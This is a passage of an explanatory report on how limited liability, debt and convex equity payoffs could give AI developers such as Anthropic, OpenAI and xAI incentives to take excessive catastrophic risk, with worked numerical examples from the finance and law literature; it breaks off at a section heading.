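# Risk-shifting incentives from limited liability and convex payoffs in AI companies

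## Equity, debt and limited liability in AI companies

In corporate finance, risk shifting means choosing a riskier course because part of the possible loss falls on someone else. Economists developed the idea for indebted companies, whose shareholders keep the gains if a gamble succeeds but leave part of the losses to lenders if it fails. The same reasoning applies to frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because an accident with such a model could cost far more than its developer owns. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective shareholders in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". How much of such a loss each of a developer's backers would bear depends on the kind of claim they hold.

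### The order of claims

A company can raise money by borrowing or by selling shares, also called equity. It owes lenders fixed sums on fixed dates, and shareholders own whatever remains after it has paid its debts. Lenders receive only interest and principal, however large the profits, so any further gain goes to shareholders.

When a company fails, its shareholders lose first. Troutman's *What Is the Absolute Priority Rule* (2025), a law firm's guide for creditors, explains the rule that American bankruptcy courts apply. Unless creditors agree otherwise, those with higher-ranking claims must receive full payment before anyone below them receives anything, so shareholders keep an interest only if every creditor is paid in full. Secured lenders, who can seize collateral such as buildings or equipment, rank above unsecured creditors such as suppliers and most bondholders. People who have won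 damages in court are usually unsecured creditors too.

Venture investors in start-ups mostly buy preferred shares, which are paid after all debts but before the common shares that founders and staff hold. A typical preferred share lets its owner either take back the original investment or convert to common shares, whichever pays more. Suppose a start-up owes lenders $60 million and has sold preferred shares for $30 million that convert into 30% of the company. If a buyer pays $50 million for the company, the lenders take all of it. If the price is $80 million, the lenders get $60 million, the preferred investors get $20 million and the common shareholders get nothing. If the price is $360 million, $300 million is left after the debt, so the preferred investors convert and get $90 million, and the other common shareholders get $210 million.

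### What limited liability does

Limited liability is the legal rule that shareholders can lose what they invested in a company but do not owe its unpaid debts or damages. In *Limited Liability and the Corporation*, an influential economic defence of the rule, Easterbrook and Fischel (1985) explain that someone who buys a $100 share risks only that $100. They note that lenders have the same protection. A bank that lends $100 to a partnership which then buries toxic waste may lose the $100, but it does not have to pay for the clean-up. General partners are an exception, since creditors can pursue their personal wealth. Courts also occasionally make shareholders pay, a practice known as piercing the corporate veil, which Easterbrook and Fischel describe as "rare, severe, and unprincipled".

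According to FindLaw's encyclopedia entry on limited liability, passive investors in Mediterranean trading voyages risked only what they had put in, and France later legalised a partnership of this type in 1671. Chartered companies gained this protection only from the 1780s.

The case for limited liability rests on how large companies raise money. A project that needs billions of dollars has to draw on thousands of people who will never meet its managers. If each of them risked a house and life savings on those managers' conduct, they would have to watch both the managers and one another closely. They would have to watch one another because, if a rich shareholder sold to a poor one, creditors would seek more from the remaining rich shareholders. Limited liability removes most of the need for this monitoring. It also makes shares tradable at a single price, since a share's value no longer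 depends on its holder's wealth, and this lets outsiders buy up a badly run company and replace its managers.

If an investor with unlimited liability spread her money evenly over fifty companies, any one of them could ruin her by failing. With limited liability, each failure costs her at most a fiftieth of her portfolio. Easterbrook and Fischel concluded that managers who work for diversified investors can accept projects that undiversified owners would have vetoed because the results are very uncertain, provided that the average result is good.

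But limited liability also lets shareholders collect all the gains from a risky activity while bearing only part of its losses. Easterbrook and Fischel thought this was a small problem for anyone who deals with the company by choice, because a lender who foresees the risk charges more interest. They concluded that the rule matters little for such creditors, since the parties could agree to limited or unlimited liability by contract. Lenders to small firms often contract around the rule by demanding personal guarantees from the owners. Large companies almost never offer such guarantees, and Easterbrook and Fischel took this as evidence that the rule benefits both shareholders and creditors.

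This inference holds only for people who had a chance to bargain. Accident victims had no such chance, so the survival of limited liability doesn't show whether they would prefer another rule. Easterbrook and Fischel conceded that victims bear some uncompensated risk, but expected companies' own reasons for buying insurance to keep it small.

### Convex payoffs and the option view of equity

Let *V* be the value of a company on the day its debts fall due, and *D* the amount it owes. Lenders receive the smaller of the two, min(*V*, *D*), and shareholders receive any surplus, max(*V* − *D*, 0). The shareholders' payoff is convex, meaning that it rises faster on the upside than it falls on the downside, so its expected value grows with the spread of outcomes. In the table, *D* is 60 and the good and bad outcomes are equally likely.

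| Spread of outcomes | *V*, bad outcome | *V*, good outcome | Average *V* | Average for shareholders | Average for lenders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 80 | 120 | 100 | 40 | 60 |
| Wide | 20 | 180 | 100 | 60 | 40 |

The company is worth 100 on average in both rows. Widening the spread creates nothing, yet it moves 20 from the lenders to the shareholders. An identity shows where the 20 comes from (E stands for the average over outcomes):

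E[max(*V* − *D*, 0)] = E[*V*] − *D* + E[max(*D* − *V*, 0)]

The first two terms on the right are what shareholders would have if they owed every debt in full. The last term is the average unpaid debt, which is the value of limited liability to shareholders. It is zero in the narrow row and 20 in the wide row.

A wider spread of outcomes helps shareholders only when the bad outcome falls below *D*. Moving from 80 and 120 to 70 and 130 would leave their expected payoff at 40. The owners of a company with little debt and plenty of cash therefore have little reason to gamble at its lenders' expense. But *D* can also include damages that a court awards after an accident, so the gamble itself may create a debt that the company cannot pay.

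Equity in an indebted company therefore resembles a call option, a contract that gives its holder the right, but not the obligation, to buy something at a fixed price. Shareholders can in effect buy the company from its creditors for *D*. If it is worth more than that, they pay and keep the difference, and if it is worth less, they walk away. Options are worth more when prices swing more widely, and equity is likewise worth more when the company's value does. The comparison fits a real company less closely than the one in the table, because real debts fall due on many dates, lenders write protections into their contracts, and owners who walk away also give up any profits the company might have earned later.

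### Bearing risk, shifting it and misjudging it

Willingness to fund long shots is not in itself evidence of risk shifting. Suppose a project costs $10 million and has a 10% chance of returning $150 million. Its average return is $15 million, and a society that turned down all such projects would be poorer. It would be unwise to put one's life savings into one of them, but a fund that holds small stakes in a hundred independent projects has only about a 1 in 38,000 chance of seeing them all fail. The fund's investors bear the risk themselves, and they can do so because they have spread it across many projects.

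Suppose the project also has a 1% chance of doing $1 billion of damage to strangers, and that the company would have nothing left to pay them with. The average harm is $10 million, so the project now loses $5 million on average when everyone is counted. Its investors still expect to gain $5 million, so they go ahead. They do so because part of the cost now falls on other people, not because they have become more willing to take risks or have miscalculated. If the strangers could collect full compensation, the investors would decline.

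Misjudgement can also lead to the same decision. If investors believed the chance of the accident to be 1 in 10,000 when it was really 1 in 100, they would go ahead even under full liability, because they would expect to pay only $100,000 on average. Better evidence might correct that mistake, but making them liable would not. The three cases are hard to tell apart from outside because each ends in a bold project. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Someone who gives such a figure has not overlooked the danger, but he may still have the odds wrong, and his reasons for going ahead may have little to do with money.

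Easterbrook and Fischel noted that diversification cannot remove risks that affect the whole economy. An AI accident large enough to damage many industries would reduce the value of most shares in a broad portfolio, so even a well-diversified investor would bear some of the harm.

### Who owns the main developers

The main AI developers in late 2026 differ considerably in who would absorb a loss. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are large listed groups with several businesses, so earnings from search, advertising, cloud computing or retailing could cover losses from AI. But a group that places its AI work in a separate subsidiary can be protected by limited liability, like any other shareholder. These groups are also raising money for AI. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* mentioned that by June Google had announced plans to raise $80 billion for its AI build-out.

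xAI, the developer of the Grok models, now belongs to the rocket and satellite company SpaceX, which went public in June 2026 at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, a figure that AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* took from the prospectus. SpaceX's AI business had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter and capital spending of more than twice that, $16.4 billion, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026). The whole company held $51.3 billion in cash at the end of September, by SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026). Shareholders who bought into rockets and satellites thus carry the AI risk too.

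OpenAI, which remains private, reportedly raised $11 billion in November at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Before that round, the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation held 26% of the company and Microsoft held 27%, and only the Foundation could appoint the board, according to *Who Owns ChatGPT?* (Pritchard, 2026). The Foundation's interest was worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (EconoTimes, 2026).

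Anthropic went public in November 2026, selling 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and sold another $26 billion of stock privately to seven technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). It expected to keep about $117 billion after fees (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Amazon then held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*). Lichtenberg gave the company's valuation as $1.5 trillion, but the outstanding shares come to about $1.1 trillion at the offer price, so the larger figure presumably includes staff options and notes not yet converted into shares. The seven founders owned 12.6% of the equity, worth $138.9 billion (24/7 Wall St., 2026, *Anthropic IPO*), but control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. A separate trust elects most of the board.

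Anthropic may have more to gain from limited liability than its cash suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that the company had $131 billion on hand before the offering. But it has also promised to spend roughly $900 billion over the coming years, nearly all of it on computing, with $70.7 billion due in the twelve months after September, Zinner found. At least $121.3 billion of the total goes to Google by July 2033 "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus, as quoted by Lichtenberg. Anthropic receives computing in return, so these commitments are not loans, but they behave somewhat like *D* in the table because the payments stay due even if revenue disappoints.

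Lenders and shareholders also overlap in practice. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the rent on it, and bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in the private sale, according to Zinner. If Anthropic failed, Broadcom could have claims as both a creditor and a shareholder.

The people who decide how much risk an AI company takes would bear different losses from a catastrophe. Anthropic's founders could lose shares worth $138.9 billion at the offer price, which gives them a strong reason for care, but once those shares are worthless, further harm would not add to their losses as shareholders. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026), the members of the company's trust are meant to be "financially disinterested". OpenAI's Foundation would lose its charitable endowment, not its directors' own savings. Like everyone else, all of these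 people might die in the catastrophe or have to live with the damage. Insurance can't be counted on to cover the remaining losses. Nolan reported that Anthropic warned in its filing that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

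## How shareholders gain by shifting risk to lenders

Widening the range of a company's possible outcomes can shift value from lenders to shareholders even if the company's average value stays the same. Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Agency costs and the theory of the firm*, showed that shareholders can also profit from a plan that makes the company worth less. Replacing safer assets or plans with riskier ones after borrowing is called asset substitution. They likened it to playing poker with borrowed money when the player can lose only a small stake of his own. They argued that nobody would lend $100 million to a business whose owner had put in $10,000, because the owner would have a strong incentive to try long shots.

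### A gamble that destroys value

Suppose an AI company owes $100 billion and must choose between two plans. Under the safe plan, it will certainly be worth $120 billion when the debt falls due. Under the gamble, it has a 25% chance of being worth $240 billion and a 75% chance of being worth $20 billion. The table shows what shareholders and lenders receive, in billions of dollars.

| | Safe plan | Gamble succeeds | Gamble fails | Gamble, average |
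|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole company | 120 | 240 | 20 | 75 |
| Lenders | 100 | 100 | 20 | 40 |
| Shareholders | 20 | 140 | 0 | 35 |

The gamble destroys $45 billion of value on average, yet shareholders expect to gain $15 billion from it. Jensen and Meckling broke such a gain into two parts. Let *S* be the value of the shares, *B* the value of the debt and *V* the value of the whole company, with subscript 1 for the safe plan and 2 for the gamble:

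*S*₂ − *S*₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂) − (*V*₁ − *V*₂)

The shareholders gain $15 billion, which is the $60 billion the lenders lose minus the $45 billion drop in the company's value. Shareholders prefer the gamble whenever the lenders' loss is larger than the drop in the company's value.

Whether it does so depends on how much the company owes. The next table keeps the same two plans and changes only the debt.

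| Debt | Shareholders, safe plan | Shareholders, gamble | Gain from gambling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 100 | 55 | −45 |
| 50 | 70 | 47.5 | −22.5 |
| 80 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 100 | 20 | 35 | 15 |
| 120 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 150 | 0 | 22.5 | 22.5 |

If the company owes $50 billion, shareholders choose the safe plan because gambling would put $70 billion of their own money at risk. If it owes $120 billion, the safe plan leaves them nothing, so they lose nothing by gambling. Their incentive to gamble is strongest at this point, on the edge of insolvency, because with more debt, lenders would take more of the payoff from a successful gamble. Few companies borrow this much at the start. They usually reach this point after losses have reduced the value of the business while the debt has stayed the same.

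### The option formula

To value a company's shares and debt under each of two plans, Jensen and Meckling used the option pricing model that Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published in 1973. Black and Scholes argued that their formula for call options also gives the value of shares in an indebted company, and Merton (1973), in *On the pricing of corporate debt*, developed the same approach for bonds. The formula for the value of the shares today is:

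*S* = *V*₀ N(*d*₁) − *D* e^(−*rT*) N(*d*₂)

*d*₁ = [ln(*V*₀/*D*) + (*r* + *σ*²/2)*T*] / (*σ*√*T*)

*d*₂ = *d*₁ − *σ*√*T*

*V*₀ is the value of the whole company today, *D* the amount it must repay, *T* the number of years until then, and *r* the interest rate on a safe loan. *σ* is volatility, a measure of how widely the company's value swings in a year. N(*x*) is the probability that a random draw from the standard bell curve falls below *x*. N(*d*₂) can be read as the chance that the company repays in full, calculated as if investors did not mind risk. The formula takes today's value of the company in the outcomes where shareholders keep it and subtracts what they pay lenders in those outcomes. The debt is worth the rest, *V*₀ − *S*.

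Take a company worth $120 billion that owes $100 billion in a year, and set *r* to zero. At a volatility of 20%, its shares are worth $22.1 billion and its debt $97.9 billion. If managers raise volatility to 60%, the shares rise to $37.1 billion and the debt falls to $82.9 billion. The effect of a small increase in volatility on the shares is:

∂*S*/∂*σ* = *V*₀ φ(*d*₁) √*T*

φ(*d*₁) is the height of the bell curve at *d*₁. Every term on the right is positive, so more volatility always raises the value of the shares. Since *V*₀ stays fixed, it lowers the value of the debt by the same amount. For a given debt, the effect is strongest when *V*₀ is close to *D*, which matches the second table.

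The formula assumes that a company's value, *V*₀, doesn't depend on how it raises money. Jensen and Meckling pointed out that asset substitution violates this assumption, because debt then changes what managers do, which changes *V*₀. They used the model to explain the incentive, not to price it exactly.

### How lenders protect themselves

Lenders can foresee this. If they expect the gamble in the $100 billion example, they will pay only $40 billion for the company's promise to repay. The owner then receives $40 billion and keeps shares worth $35 billion, a total of $75 billion. If he could convince lenders that he would follow the safe plan, he would receive $100 billion and keep shares worth $20 billion, a total of $120 billion. Jensen and Meckling concluded that the owner bears the cost of his own incentive to gamble, provided that lenders judge it correctly. He would therefore give up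 as much as $45 billion to commit himself to the safe plan.

Lenders cannot make up for the gamble by charging a higher interest rate. If they want to recover $100 billion on average and expect the company to gamble, even a promise of the full $240 billion from a success would give them an expected return of only $75 billion. A higher rate also makes gambling more attractive to shareholders. If the company owed $110 billion, shareholders would get $10 billion from the safe plan and an average of $32.5 billion from the gamble, so the extra amount they expect from gambling would grow from $15 billion to $22.5 billion.

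Lenders therefore also restrict the borrower through covenants, which are contract terms that commonly limit dividends and further borrowing or require the company to keep enough working capital. Jensen and Meckling doubted that covenants could ever be complete, because lenders would in effect have to run the company to rule out every risky decision. Short-term loans also protect lenders, who can refuse to renew them if they dislike the company's new plans.

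Collateral can also keep a company from selling the pledged assets to pay for a gamble. It works best when the assets hold their value after the borrower fails. Specialised AI chips may not hold theirs, because a collapse in demand for AI would hurt the borrower and lower the resale price of its chips at the same time.

Convertible debt lets lenders exchange their loan for shares, so they can share in the gains if the company succeeds. If the lenders in the example could convert into 70% of the company, they would do so after a successful gamble and take $168 billion of the $240 billion. The original shareholders would then expect $18 billion from gambling, less than the $20 billion they get from the safe plan. A right to convert into half of the company would not remove the incentive to gamble, because shareholders would still expect $30 billion from it.

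Debt can also lead shareholders to turn down good investments because lenders would collect the benefit, a point Jensen and Meckling credited to Stewart Myers. Suppose a company owes $100 billion and is on course to be worth $70 billion. Its shareholders could pay $10 billion for a safety measure that would raise its value to $95 billion. The measure is worth two and a half times its cost, but the company would still be worth less than it owes, so lenders would receive the whole $25 billion gain and shareholders would refuse to pay. For an AI developer in financial trouble, this neglect of precautions could matter as much as shareholders' willingness to take on risky projects.

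### What companies do when they are in trouble

Eugene Fama and Merton Miller worked through a similar example earlier, in 1972, and judged that such conflicts were probably unimportant in practice. Jensen and Meckling answered that only data could settle the matter. In a review of earlier studies, Chen and Duchin describe the evidence as mixed.

*Do Firms Engage in Risk-Shifting?* (Gilje, 2016) provides the most direct test, using data on 184 American oil and gas companies, which must report separately what they spend on exploration and on developing known fields. Exploration is much riskier, since 26.4% of exploratory wells failed, compared with 4.3% of development wells. In years when a company's debt was in the top quarter of the sample, the share of its investment that went to exploration was lower by 21.6% of the average share. If shareholders were shifting risk to lenders, companies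 with heavy debts should have explored more.

This pattern might arise because companies borrow more when they already plan to take fewer risks. To test this, Gilje looked at the collapses in energy prices in 1998 and 2008, which no company controlled. He compared companies that had similar debts beforehand but different mixes of oil and gas, so the price falls hurt some more than others. In an earlier draft (Gilje, 2015), the estimated chance of default rose from 3% to 44% among the companies hit hardest, and from 4% to 18% in the comparison group. The companies hit hardest cut exploration's share of their investment by about 24 percentage points relative to that group, equal to 75.3% of the sample average.

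Risk shifting should have been likely to show up among oil companies, because drilling a well takes at most a few months and a lucky strike can rescue a company before its debts fall due. Most research projects take too long to do this. In 13% of the yearly observations, companies found reserves worth at least ten times what they had spent on exploration.

Gilje found that the cuts were largest among companies with more bank debt, shorter loans and tighter covenants. The banks' contracts set financial targets but no limits on exploration. A company close to missing a target had reason to avoid a string of dry wells. Companies did not end up with bank loans at random, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the price shocks. But it suggests that lenders can restrain risks their contracts don't mention.

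Gilje cites two other studies with similar findings. Andrade and Kaplan (1998) examined 31 companies in financial distress and found no sign of large or unusually risky investments. Rauh (2009) found that companies took less risk with their pension funds as their finances worsened.

The main contrary result is from Eisdorfer (2008), who found that distressed companies invested more when volatility rose. A healthy company that can postpone a project will often wait when the outlook becomes more uncertain, but investing more makes sense if a distressed company's shareholders hold something like an option. Eisdorfer's evidence is less direct than Gilje's because he infers the motive from how much companies invest, not from a measure of each project's risk.

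Aretz, Banerjee and Pryshchepa (2018) help to reconcile these findings by examining how industrial companies reacted when a hurricane pushed them closer to default. Moderately distressed companies closed low-risk lines of business, including ones with good prospects, and afterwards failed unusually often. According to *In the Path of the Storm*, a summary of the same research, these changes hurt the companies' creditors. Highly distressed companies did not become riskier. Aretz and colleagues concluded from data on broken covenants that creditors had gained enough control to stop them. The shareholders with the most to gain from a gamble may therefore be the least able to take one, and the danger may be greatest somewhat earlier, when a company is in difficulty but has not yet broken its covenants.

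Finance chiefs say the problem has little effect on how they borrow. Graham and Harvey (2001) surveyed 392 of them and asked how much various considerations affected their borrowing, on a scale from 0 (not important) to 4 (very important). Making the company less likely to want risky projects scored 0.53 as a reason to use short-term debt, and companies with heavy debts rated it no higher than those with light debts. Protecting bondholders scored 0.62 as a reason to issue convertible debt. But these low scores don't show that lenders ignore risk-shifting, because an executive could agree to a bank's demand for a short loan without thinking about risk-shifting at all.

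Debt can also distort decisions by making companies hurry. *Drilling and Debt* (Gilje, Loutskina and Murphy, 2020) found that, among 69 oil and gas companies, those with heavy debts completed projects early, even though this reduced long-run returns. They did this especially before renegotiating their debts, apparently to have more collateral to show lenders. An AI developer that needed to refinance might likewise release a model early, since a product with paying customers would reassure lenders more than another six months of testing. If this extrapolation from oil companies holds, the need to reassure lenders can increase risk even when nobody intends to gamble.

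### Who owes the debt behind AI computing

An AI developer can train models in a data centre rented from a special-purpose company, which owns only that data centre and borrows against it to pay for construction. If the loan is non-recourse, lenders can collect only from the special-purpose company's building, equipment and rent. If a parent company has guaranteed the loan, they can also pursue the parent's other assets.

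Suppose a data centre costs $10 billion. Lenders provide $8 billion and the parent company provides $2 billion. The tenant then collapses and the site sells for $5 billion. If the lenders have no recourse to the parent, they lose $3 billion and the parent loses its $2 billion. If the parent has guaranteed the full debt, it also covers the lenders' $3 billion loss, as long as it can pay, and loses $5 billion in total.

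In either case the tenant decides how much risk to take with its models. The loan's covenants bind the special-purpose company, which may have no say in the tenant's research or product releases. The tenant can therefore shift risk to lenders it has never borrowed from. Those lenders can protect themselves only indirectly, for instance by insisting on a guarantee or refusing to finance a building whose tenant looks unsafe. The bank loans in Gilje's sample gave lenders much more direct influence, because the company that owed the money also chose where to drill.

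Anthropic's commitments to buy computing capacity raise a similar problem, because the suppliers would resemble lenders if Anthropic could not pay. They would probably lose less than the face value of the contracts, because they could rent the unused capacity to someone else. They would lose most if demand for computing had fallen everywhere, which is also when Anthropic would be most likely to default.

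Google is both one of these suppliers and a large shareholder in Anthropic, but its shares protect it less than convertible debt would. If a company succeeds, a convertible lender can swap its debt for new shares, which dilutes the other shareholders and so gives them less to gain from taking big risks. Google's existing shares have no such effect, and they carry no votes, so Google can't use them to block a risky plan.

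### Developers with too little debt for the mechanism to matter

Debt gives shareholders little reason to gamble if it is small compared with the company's value. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has $100 billion of debt due in one year. By the option formula, raising its volatility from 20% to 60% would move only about $3 million from lenders to shareholders. If the debt were due in five years, the transfer would be $6.3 billion, or 0.6% of the company's value. If the plan that raised volatility also reduced the company's value by 1%, it would cost shareholders more than they gained from lenders.

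The classical mechanism probably matters little for Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon, because they have large businesses outside AI. The exception would be a project that one of them financed through a separate company without a guarantee. OpenAI's reported valuation of $1.25 trillion gives it a similar cushion if its debts and purchase commitments are small by comparison.

Anthropic is less financially secure but still far from insolvent. Its cash after going public, about $248 billion, was more than three times the commitments due in the twelve months after September, and its shares were worth several times as much at the offer price. SpaceX, which owns xAI, held enough cash at the end of September to cover only about three more quarters of AI capital spending at the latest pace, though its high valuation should let it raise more by selling shares.

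These cushions consist mostly of expected profits, so a disappointing year could shrink them quickly while the commitments stayed in place. If the value of the trillion-dollar company above fell to $120 billion, the same increase in volatility would transfer $15 billion from lenders to shareholders within a year. The incentive for asset substitution is therefore weak for the richest developers in late 2026, but it could become strong for those whose growth stalls.

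Even then, lenders would bear only part of the harm from a serious accident. If a disaster wiped out the trillion-dollar company, its shareholders would lose $900 billion and its lenders $100 billion. The people injured would also be creditors of the company, though they never agreed to lend to it.

### Expected government rescue

Lenders have less reason to restrain a company if they expect the government to repay them. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) uses the term "charity hazard" for the weaker incentive to take care when a bailout or subsidy might limit someone's losses. Trout, who works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, counts it among the distortions that insurers might correct.

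A government rescue can encourage gambling even if shareholders receive no public money. In the $100 billion example, suppose lenders are sure that the government will cover any shortfall but let shareholders lose everything. Lenders would then pay the full $100 billion for the company's promise even if they expected the gamble. The owner would receive that sum and keep shares worth $35 billion, for a total of $135 billion. He could get only $120 billion by committing himself to the safe plan, so he no longer wants to do so. Taxpayers would lose $60 billion on average.

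Even an uncertain rescue can change these incentives. If *q* is the probability that the government steps in after a failure, lenders will pay 40 + 60*q* billion dollars for the promise, and the owner prefers the gamble when *q* is above 75%. Below that level, he would still rather commit to the safe plan, but lenders have less to gain from holding him to it. At a *q* of 50%, the gamble costs them $30 billion on average, compared with $60 billion if there were no chance of a rescue, so they have reason to spend less on monitoring.

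Supporters of a public backstop can reply that the failure of a large AI company would also hurt people who had no part in its risk-taking. Jensen and Meckling noted that buyers of large computers depend on the manufacturer's survival for maintenance and software, much as bondholders depend on it for repayment. Hospitals or banks that had built their systems around one developer's models would similarly depend on that developer's survival.

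But a government can protect such customers without repaying lenders. Jensen and Meckling stressed that bankruptcy and liquidation are different. A bankrupt company can go on operating under new owners, and its creditors should break it up only if its parts are worth more separately. In a study they cited of eleven railway bankruptcies, legal and administrative costs averaged 2.5% of the company's value three years earlier, not counting lost customers and managers' time. A government that wanted to keep an AI service running could lend to the company during bankruptcy and still leave its earlier lenders with their losses. It could also charge for a guarantee in advance, but a fair price for the one in the example would be $60 billion, and the company would have no reason to buy it at that price.

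If governments backed AI lending, research on banks in the savings and loan and subprime mortgage crises would become a better guide to AI companies, and the restraint Gilje found among oil companies would become a worse one. Gilje doubted that the bank research applied to industrial companies, because governments are so involved in finance. For start-ups, Chen and Duchin cite Denes (2018), who found that when venture funds used government-backed borrowing, the distressed companies in their portfolios shifted risk.

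## Harms larger than a company can pay for

Lenders who suspect a company of gambling can charge more interest, add covenants to the loan or refuse to lend. People who might be injured in an accident can't protect themselves in these ways, and if their losses exceed the company's assets, some will go unpaid. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, analyzed how the possibility of unpaid damages affects a company's decisions before any accident. He called an injurer judgment-proof if it could not pay the full damages a court might award. Even a company with large assets can be judgment-proof. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million of assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant, which could cause billions of dollars of damage.

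### How a company chooses its level of care

Let *x* be the amount a company spends on care, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of care, *H* the harm an accident would do, and *A* the assets that victims could recover. More care makes an accident less likely, but each extra dollar helps less than the one before. Suppose that the law imposes strict liability, so the company owes damages for any accident it causes, however careful it was. A company that considers only money will choose the *x* that minimises

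*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*H*, *A*)

Society as a whole does best with the *x* that minimises

*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

If the company can pay for all the harm, these expressions are identical and liability gives it the right incentive. If *A* is smaller than *H*, the company acts as if an accident would cost only *A*. In Shavell's example, a person with $30,000 would treat a liability of $100,000 just like one of $30,000.

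The best level of care for society satisfies −*p*′(*x*)*H* = 1, so the last dollar spent prevents one dollar of harm on average. The company stops spending when −*p*′(*x*)*A* = 1, although another dollar would still prevent *H*/*A* dollars of harm on average.

Suppose an AI company has recoverable assets of $100 billion and a 1% chance each year of an accident that would do $10,000 billion of harm, about a third of annual US economic output. A safeguard costing $5 billion a year would cut the chance to 0.5%. The table shows the average yearly harm in billions of dollars.

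| | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damages the company pays | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Harm that victims bear unpaid | 99 | 49.5 | 49.5 |
| Total harm | 100 | 50 | 50 |

Society would gain ten times what the safeguard costs, but the company would gain only a tenth of the cost, so it does without the safeguard. Shareholders would need at least $1 trillion at stake to break even.

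Real companies can usually choose how much to spend on safety, so suppose that every $5 billion spent halves the remaining chance of an accident. The next table shows how much a company would then spend in a year, depending on its assets. All amounts are in billions of dollars.

| Recoverable assets | Spending on care | Yearly chance of the accident | Average yearly harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 1% | 100 |
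| 1,000 | 2.4 | 0.72% | 72 |
| 3,000 | 10.3 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 10,000 | 19.0 | 0.07% | 7 |

The company spends nothing on precautions if its assets are below about $720 billion. Above that, it spends more as its assets grow, but it reaches the best level for society only when it can pay for the whole accident. Shavell proved that this pattern holds generally under strict liability.

Courts often apply a negligence rule instead, under which a company owes damages only if it took less care than the law requires. Shavell found that this rule gives companies with limited assets a stronger incentive to take care, because taking the required care frees them from liability. If the law required the $5 billion safeguard, installing it would save a company its full expected damages, or 1% of its assets, compared with 0.5% under strict liability. The company would therefore install it once its assets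 passed $500 billion instead of $1,000 billion. The company with $100 billion would still not install it, because it would save only $1 billion.

Liability is also supposed to discourage activities that do more harm than good. Suppose the AI company's model is worth $20 billion a year to everyone who benefits from it. Even at the best possible level of care, running it would require $19 billion of precautions and cause $7 billion of expected harm, for a net loss of $6 billion. The company would run it anyway if it collected more than the $1 billion it expects to pay in damages. A negligence rule does not solve this, because a company that takes the required care pays nothing for the harm it still causes.

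### When limited assets lead to too much care

Shavell assumed for simplicity that care does not use up any of the company's money. If it does, a company heading for bankruptcy is partly spending money that its victims would otherwise have received. According to Trout, T. Randolph Beard showed in 1990 that this acts as a subsidy for care and can even lead a company to take more care than is efficient.

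Suppose a company with $90 million has a 60% chance of causing $100 million of harm, and a $20 million precaution would cut that chance to 45%. The precaution would prevent only $15 million of harm on average, so from society's point of view it is not worth its cost. But it raises the average amount the owners keep from $36 million (a 40% chance of keeping $90 million) to $38.5 million (a 55% chance of keeping $70 million), so they buy it. The victims are then worse off by $7.5 million on average, because the company has less money left to pay them if the harm occurs.

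This effect is large only when accidents are likely. With probability *p*, the company would have lost the money to its victims anyway, so a dollar of care costs its owners only 1 − *p* dollars. The AI safeguard leaves a 0.5% chance of an accident, so the subsidy on $5 billion of spending is $25 million. The company would still be almost $4.5 billion worse off, so Beard's result gives little reassurance about rare catastrophes. Trout adds that the subsidy applies only to care that makes accidents less likely, not to care that makes them less severe.

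### Victims as involuntary creditors

A put option is the right to sell something at a fixed price, whatever its value. Limited liability gives shareholders a similar right against accident victims, because shareholders can hand over the company and owe nothing more. In the example, the company would give up $100 billion of assets and be released from a $10,000 billion debt. The option would be worth the difference, $9,900 billion, and at a 1% chance of an accident its average value is $99 billion a year.

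A lender would charge for such an option. If potential victims could charge a fair price for it, they would ask for $99 billion a year without the safeguard and $49.5 billion with it. The company would then install the safeguard, since spending $5 billion would save it $49.5 billion in fees and $0.5 billion in expected damages. The victims could also demand a covenant requiring the safeguard. But they are involuntary creditors, who never agreed to lend. They may be scattered across many countries and unaware that they are at risk, so they don't collect a fee or negotiate terms.

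Lenders can't be relied on to bargain on victims' behalf. Together, everyone who has a contract with the company, including its shareholders, can lose at most $100 billion, so even if they cooperated perfectly, they would pay no more than $0.5 billion for the safeguard. Secured borrowing can make matters worse. If lenders held $60 billion of fully secured debt, they would lose nothing, shareholders would have only $40 billion to lose, and victims could collect at most $40 billion.

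Easterbrook and Fischel expected companies to buy enough insurance to keep victims' uncompensated losses small. Shavell's analysis casts doubt on this for the largest harms. If the person with $30,000 bought full cover against a $100,000 liability, 70% of the premium would pay for losses he would never have had to bear. For the AI company the proportion is 99%. A fair premium for full cover would be $100 billion a year, as much as the company owns, while without insurance it would expect to pay $1 billion a year in damages. Shavell showed that a company indifferent to risk would buy no cover at all if its assets were smaller than the possible harm. Owners who dislike risk would buy it only if their assets exceeded a certain level.

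Voluntary insurance may not make a company careful either. An insurer can charge less to companies that install a safety device if it can check that they have done so. But if the insurer can't tell how well a company trains its operators, a fully insured company has no financial reason to train them properly.

### Evidence from polluters and oil producers

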